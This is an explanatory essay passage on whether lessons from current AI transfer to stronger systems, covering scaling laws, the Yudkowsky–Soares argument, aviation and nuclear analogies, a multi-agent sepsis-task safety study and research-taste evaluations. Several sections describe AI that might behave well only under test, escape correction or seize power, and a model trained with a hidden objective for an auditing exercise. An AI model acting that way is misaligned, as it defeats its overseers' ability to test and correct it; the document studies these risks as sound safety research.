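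Sutton drew his rule from past cases, but he also explained why it held. Computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan each project as if the amount available were fixed. This explanation implies that the rule should fail where something other than computation limits progress. Medicine is one example, because a program can't treat a million patients to see who recovers, the way it can play millions of games of Go against itself.

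The record also supports Sutton's argument a little less clearly than he suggested. The chess program that beat Kasparov evaluated positions using rules that a grandmaster had helped its builders refine. Sutton's four examples are also all famous successes, and he doesn't count the projects that added computation and made no progress.

Sutton's lesson looks stronger in 2026 than when he wrote it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist writes that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the results of one much simpler process, training a program to predict a very large collection of data. Designers did not have to write down the rules of grammar or chemistry. But the data consist largely of what people know, so only the designers' own knowledge became less important.

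More computation hasn't been enough by itself either. Today's language models also depend on the transformer, a better network design introduced in 2017, and on a second stage of training called reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The transformer and reinforcement learning are both general methods, so their role is compatible with Sutton's rule, but it contradicts the cruder version, in which designers only need to buy more chips.

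The lesson also doesn't imply that one system should do everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and their coauthors, accepts Sutton's argument but distinguishes how much designers know about a subject from how narrowly a system focuses on it. Designers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

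### From small models to large ones

Training a large model is so expensive that designers want to know in advance how well it will do. They train small ones, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extend it. The usual formula is

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, p is the number of adjustable connections (parameters) and d is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became. Designers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the small models. One influential estimate put a at about 0.34, so ten times as many parameters cut the second term by slightly more than half.

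The two best-known studies disagreed about how to spend a larger budget. In 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues concluded that designers should increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that both should grow at the same rate. With 100 times the computation, the advice was:

| Rule | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's (2020) | About 29 times as many | About 3.5 times as much |
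| Hoffmann's (2022) | 10 times as many | 10 times as much |

DeepMind tested the newer rule by training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. It did better than an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion pieces of text with roughly the same computation. Designers following the earlier rule had therefore spent about two years building models that were too big for their data. The earlier rule failed because the researchers had measured the small models in a misleading way, not because a new cause had appeared at large scale.

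Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, suggest why this is so easy to do. Every model has settings that its designers must choose, such as how much to adjust the connections after each error, and small models are much more sensitive to them. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible result. With 134 million, 28.1% did. Someone who tries four settings at random therefore has a

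1 − (1 − 0.079)⁴ ≈ 28%

chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The small model will often look worse than it really is, and any line through the two results will have the wrong slope.

When Lourie and colleagues tried only four settings for each model size, they found no scaling law. With 64 settings they found one, and with 256 it was accurate. But they tested its predictions on models of 268 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of DeepMind's larger model, and they warn that small errors compound when people extend the curve further.

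Some improvements also don't show up in small models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves about 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. A designer who kept only what worked well in small trials might discard it.

Customers want a model that can do particular tasks, and even an accurate forecast of its loss isn't enough to predict how well it will do them. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

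A scaling law predicts the loss a designer will get from a given recipe, amount of data and number of parameters. It doesn't predict how quickly designers will find better recipes, though people sometimes confuse it with a trend over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for models going back to 2022. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong, but this doesn't refute scaling laws.

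Scaling laws are therefore a good example of precedent that works under known conditions. Designers can predict the loss of a somewhat larger model of the same kind quite well, but they have much less evidence to rely on when they change the design, make a model several sizes larger, or try to predict its behavior.

### Succeeding on the first attempt

How a model behaves is the subject of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the usual way of learning from mistakes will fail here. Developers have shown that they can produce a capable AI without understanding how it thinks, which Yudkowsky had not expected in 2008. He and Soares now treat this as a reason for alarm, because people who don't know how a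 system works can't be sure what it will try to do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. While AI systems are too weak to overpower people, developers can find their faults and correct them.
2. At some point a system becomes strong enough that a serious fault would let it escape correction for good.
3. That system will differ from the ones developers tested. It will have abilities and options that the weaker ones lacked, and it may recognize tests and behave well only during them.
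4. The methods must therefore work the first time, under conditions in which nobody has tried them.
5. Engineers seldom manage this even with machines they understand well, and nobody understands AI that well.

This is the general argument against precedent applied to a case with no second chance. Even careful developers could pass every test they can think of and still be relying on an assumption that holds only for weaker systems.

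How strong the argument is depends on how many kinds of fault appear for the first time in the stronger system. Suppose there are k of them, and that each independently has a probability p of causing a disaster. The chance of getting through is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 10%, that chance is 90% with one such fault but only about 35% with ten. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect think k is large and p is high. Developers can reduce the number of faults they already know about but can't count the ones that no existing system has.

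### The case for learning from current models

Most AI developers think they can approach the danger in steps. OpenAI has long called its approach "iterative deployment," meaning it releases a system, watches what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next one. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need to work with the most capable models because some faults don't appear in weaker ones. On this view, each new model is only somewhat stronger than the last, so developers can predict how it will behave, check the prediction and find out how well their methods transfer.

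The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes another part of the argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He grants that an AI's motives may be quite alien but holds that it could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter." A guide dog can stop at a curb without understanding traffic as its owner does. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic after writing the essay, hopes people can control each generation of AI well enough to use its work to help make the next one safe.

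This lowers the standard for alignment, since developers need reliable behavior in certain situations rather than perfect values. But the most important situations include those in which the AI could seize power, and developers can test these only in simulation. If the AI can tell a simulation from reality, its good behavior in simulation may not carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares could also ask who will check an AI that is used to check its successor.

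The case for small steps also depends on the steps staying small. If capabilities improve several times as fast and companies release models at the same intervals, each model will differ more from the last one they studied. OpenAI's figures suggest that this may be happening. Some developers have responded by looking for ways to slow down. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss could help show how big the next step is, but it can't show whether a model is aligned, since it measures only how well the model predicts text before the later training that teaches it how to behave.

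Pachocki, who favors continuing under such limits, shares some of the pessimists' concerns. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he describes AI as an intellect that people don't fully understand. He thinks rewarding good behavior in training is effective but fragile, because it depends on which situations the training covers. Mowshowitz (2026), in a summary also called *An Alien Mind*, reports Pachocki's position that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary but cannot make the world safe by itself.

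Both sides expect current methods to fail somewhere, but they disagree about whether the failures will come early enough to fix. Successes with today's models can't settle this, because both sides expect them. If a method kept working through several large jumps in ability, and its supporters predicted the results beforehand, that would be evidence for iteration, while a fault that no earlier model had shown any sign of would be evidence against it.

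### Evolution, airliners and reactors

Since nobody has aligned a superhuman AI, people on both sides use other precedents. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people a liking for sweet food and sex, which used to promote survival and reproduction, rather than making descendants their main concern. Once people had the means, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Similarly, an AI might acquire motives that produce the right behavior in training and very different behavior once it has more options.

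The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to this kind of comparison in 2023. Evolution selects genes and can't adjust what a person learns during life, whereas developers train the network itself, choose its lessons and can change them when something goes wrong. This difference makes evolution a poor guide to how badly training will miss its target, but rewarding behavior still leaves the motive behind it uncertain. Pachocki draws the opposite conclusion from the difference, arguing that because machine intelligence did not come from human evolution, nobody should assume that it will share human morality.

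People who favor iteration often mention aviation, which became extremely safe after decades of crashes and investigations. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air and killed 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal split from fatigue. The manufacturer had tested a section of cabin for this, but it had already put that section under unusually high pressure, which accidentally made the metal last longer. Designers learned from the crashes and built better airliners.

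They could do so because the damage was limited to two aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the damage from a failure of superhuman AI would not be limited. The Comet also illustrates their worry about tests, since the manufacturer got good results from a part that differed from the real ones in a way nobody had noticed. The dispute is therefore more about how much of the world an early AI failure would affect than about whether aviation improved.

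Nuclear engineering provides both cautionary and encouraging examples. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Chernobyl, where the reactor ran out of control in seconds during a safety test. But the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, worked on the first attempt. Enrico Fermi's team built it in layers of graphite and uranium, measured the neutrons as the layers were added, and calculated in advance which layer would make the reaction sustain itself.

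Twelve years later, American physicists exploded a hydrogen bomb in a test called Castle Bravo. They expected it to release about as much energy as 6 million tons of TNT, but it released as much as 15 million tons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but at those energies it contributed a great deal. The fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

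Fermi approached a dangerous threshold in small steps and succeeded because the same process governed both sides of it and he knew how to measure that process. The bomb's designers extended what they knew past the point where another reaction became important. Developers who approach superhuman AI step by step hope to succeed as Fermi did, but they have no way to measure an AI's motives as he measured neutrons.

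### Safe alone, less safe in a team

Some questions about transfer can now be tested experimentally. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that behaves responsibly by itself also does so in a team of copies. They used five of Anthropic's models as agents, which can write files, run programs and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445. In the other main task, agents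 wrote a program to recommend news articles, and the most viewed articles were mostly misinformation.

The researchers compared one agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran most combinations about 30 times. The table shows how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
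| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

A developer who had tested only Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 on the sepsis task would have concluded that teams were nearly as safe as single agents. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on that task and the smallest on the other, so a good result on one task did not guarantee a good result on the other. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a property developers have tested will disappear when conditions change, and this is a small, harmless example.

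Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in people since the 1960s. For example, a bystander is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. In the teams, each programmer tended to stick to its own part, and agents were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients, and try to fix it. When the researchers allowed for these three behaviors statistically, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4.

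This supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because runs in which agents tested more may have differed in other ways. They also had an AI model classify the behavior and told it how each run turned out, though they required it to quote evidence from the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The researchers then tried remedies that human organizations use. Group chats and peer review among agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety didn't either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, worked better, although results were uneven for two of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. In a third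 set of tasks, writing proposals for consulting clients, an independent ethics lead brought a team of Opus 4.1 agents above the single agent's score.

So only one of several equally familiar practices carried over. A safety lead probably helps because, in human and AI teams alike, nobody otherwise has the job of checking the whole. The causes of that gap may be quite different. People often hold back because they are embarrassed or assume someone else has acted, while the agents may have just followed narrow instructions. A remedy can transfer even when part of its explanation does not, but the researchers had to run the experiment to find out which remedy would.

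All five models came from one company, and the study treated the single agent's choices as the ideal. Even so, the results also support iteration, because the researchers found a fault that appeared only under new conditions, traced a likely cause and largely repaired it without putting real patients at risk.

### Who chooses better experiments?

Researchers need good rules of thumb for deciding which experiments to run, and models now appear to have some. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful requests. None of the problems had a published solution to copy.

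A model or an expert proposed each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer ran them all. This separated the choice of experiments from coding skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and paid them to read the relevant literature first. They used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard and gave each model six attempts.

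They scored efficiency as

(computing time the expert needed) ÷ (computing time the model needed)

to reach the same result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, so it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

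Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. A model can reach the expert's score much sooner without going much beyond it, so it matters which rate a forecaster uses.

Experts still had some advantages. The strongest began by repeating an experiment to see how much the results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely did this. Checking for chance variation is one of the oldest habits in experimental science, and it carried over well to these new problems.

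Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted. Most either followed a known recipe or combined known parts, a few modified one of the parts, and none contained a wholly new part. The experts' solutions were 20% known recipes, 72% combinations and 8% modifications, so none of theirs contained a wholly new part either. Old ideas were enough for everyone on these problems, as they seem to have been for some of the recent proofs in mathematics. The results therefore don't show how well models would do on a problem that needed a new idea.

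### Problems without quick feedback

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback. Scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes, and the researcher could use each score to plan the next experiment. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring method on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, these drops could be due to chance. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the scores visible.

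*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested models' judgment before any results were in. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed experiments, ranked them and predicted which would succeed. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked proposals matched the judges' favorite more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than the first proposal each model wrote down. Models may therefore be better at learning from experiments than at choosing beforehand which ones to run.

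Many of the most important questions in AI design offer much slower feedback, or none that comes in time.

| Design question | How people can find out | When they will know |
|---|---|---|
| Which training recipe suits a small model? | Score it on new data | Within hours |
| Is a team of agents as safe as one? | Run a simulated task many times | Within days |
| Does the recipe still work in a far larger model? | Train the large model | After weeks or months |
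| Will an AI that could escape human control accept it? | Build one | Possibly too late to correct it |

Slow feedback makes a rule of thumb more valuable but harder to check. Suppose one of 64 possible designs works, and each trial rules out half of those that remain, so six trials are enough to find it. A rule that correctly narrows the choice to four designs saves four trials, which is 40 minutes if a trial takes ten minutes and a year if it takes three months. If no trial is possible, the rule raises the chance of choosing correctly from 1 in 64 to 1 in 4. But if the rule wrongly excludes the design that works, a designer with ten-minute trials will find out within the hour, while one who can't run trials will find out only when the chosen design fails.

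Researchers can sometimes answer a slow question faster by building a test case whose answer they already know. In 2025 a group led by Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't examine its inner workings or training data, did not. Because the organizers knew the answer, they could score the teams within days instead of waiting for a hidden objective to cause harm. An objective that arose by accident might be harder to find, and nobody would have a known answer to check the teams' findings against.
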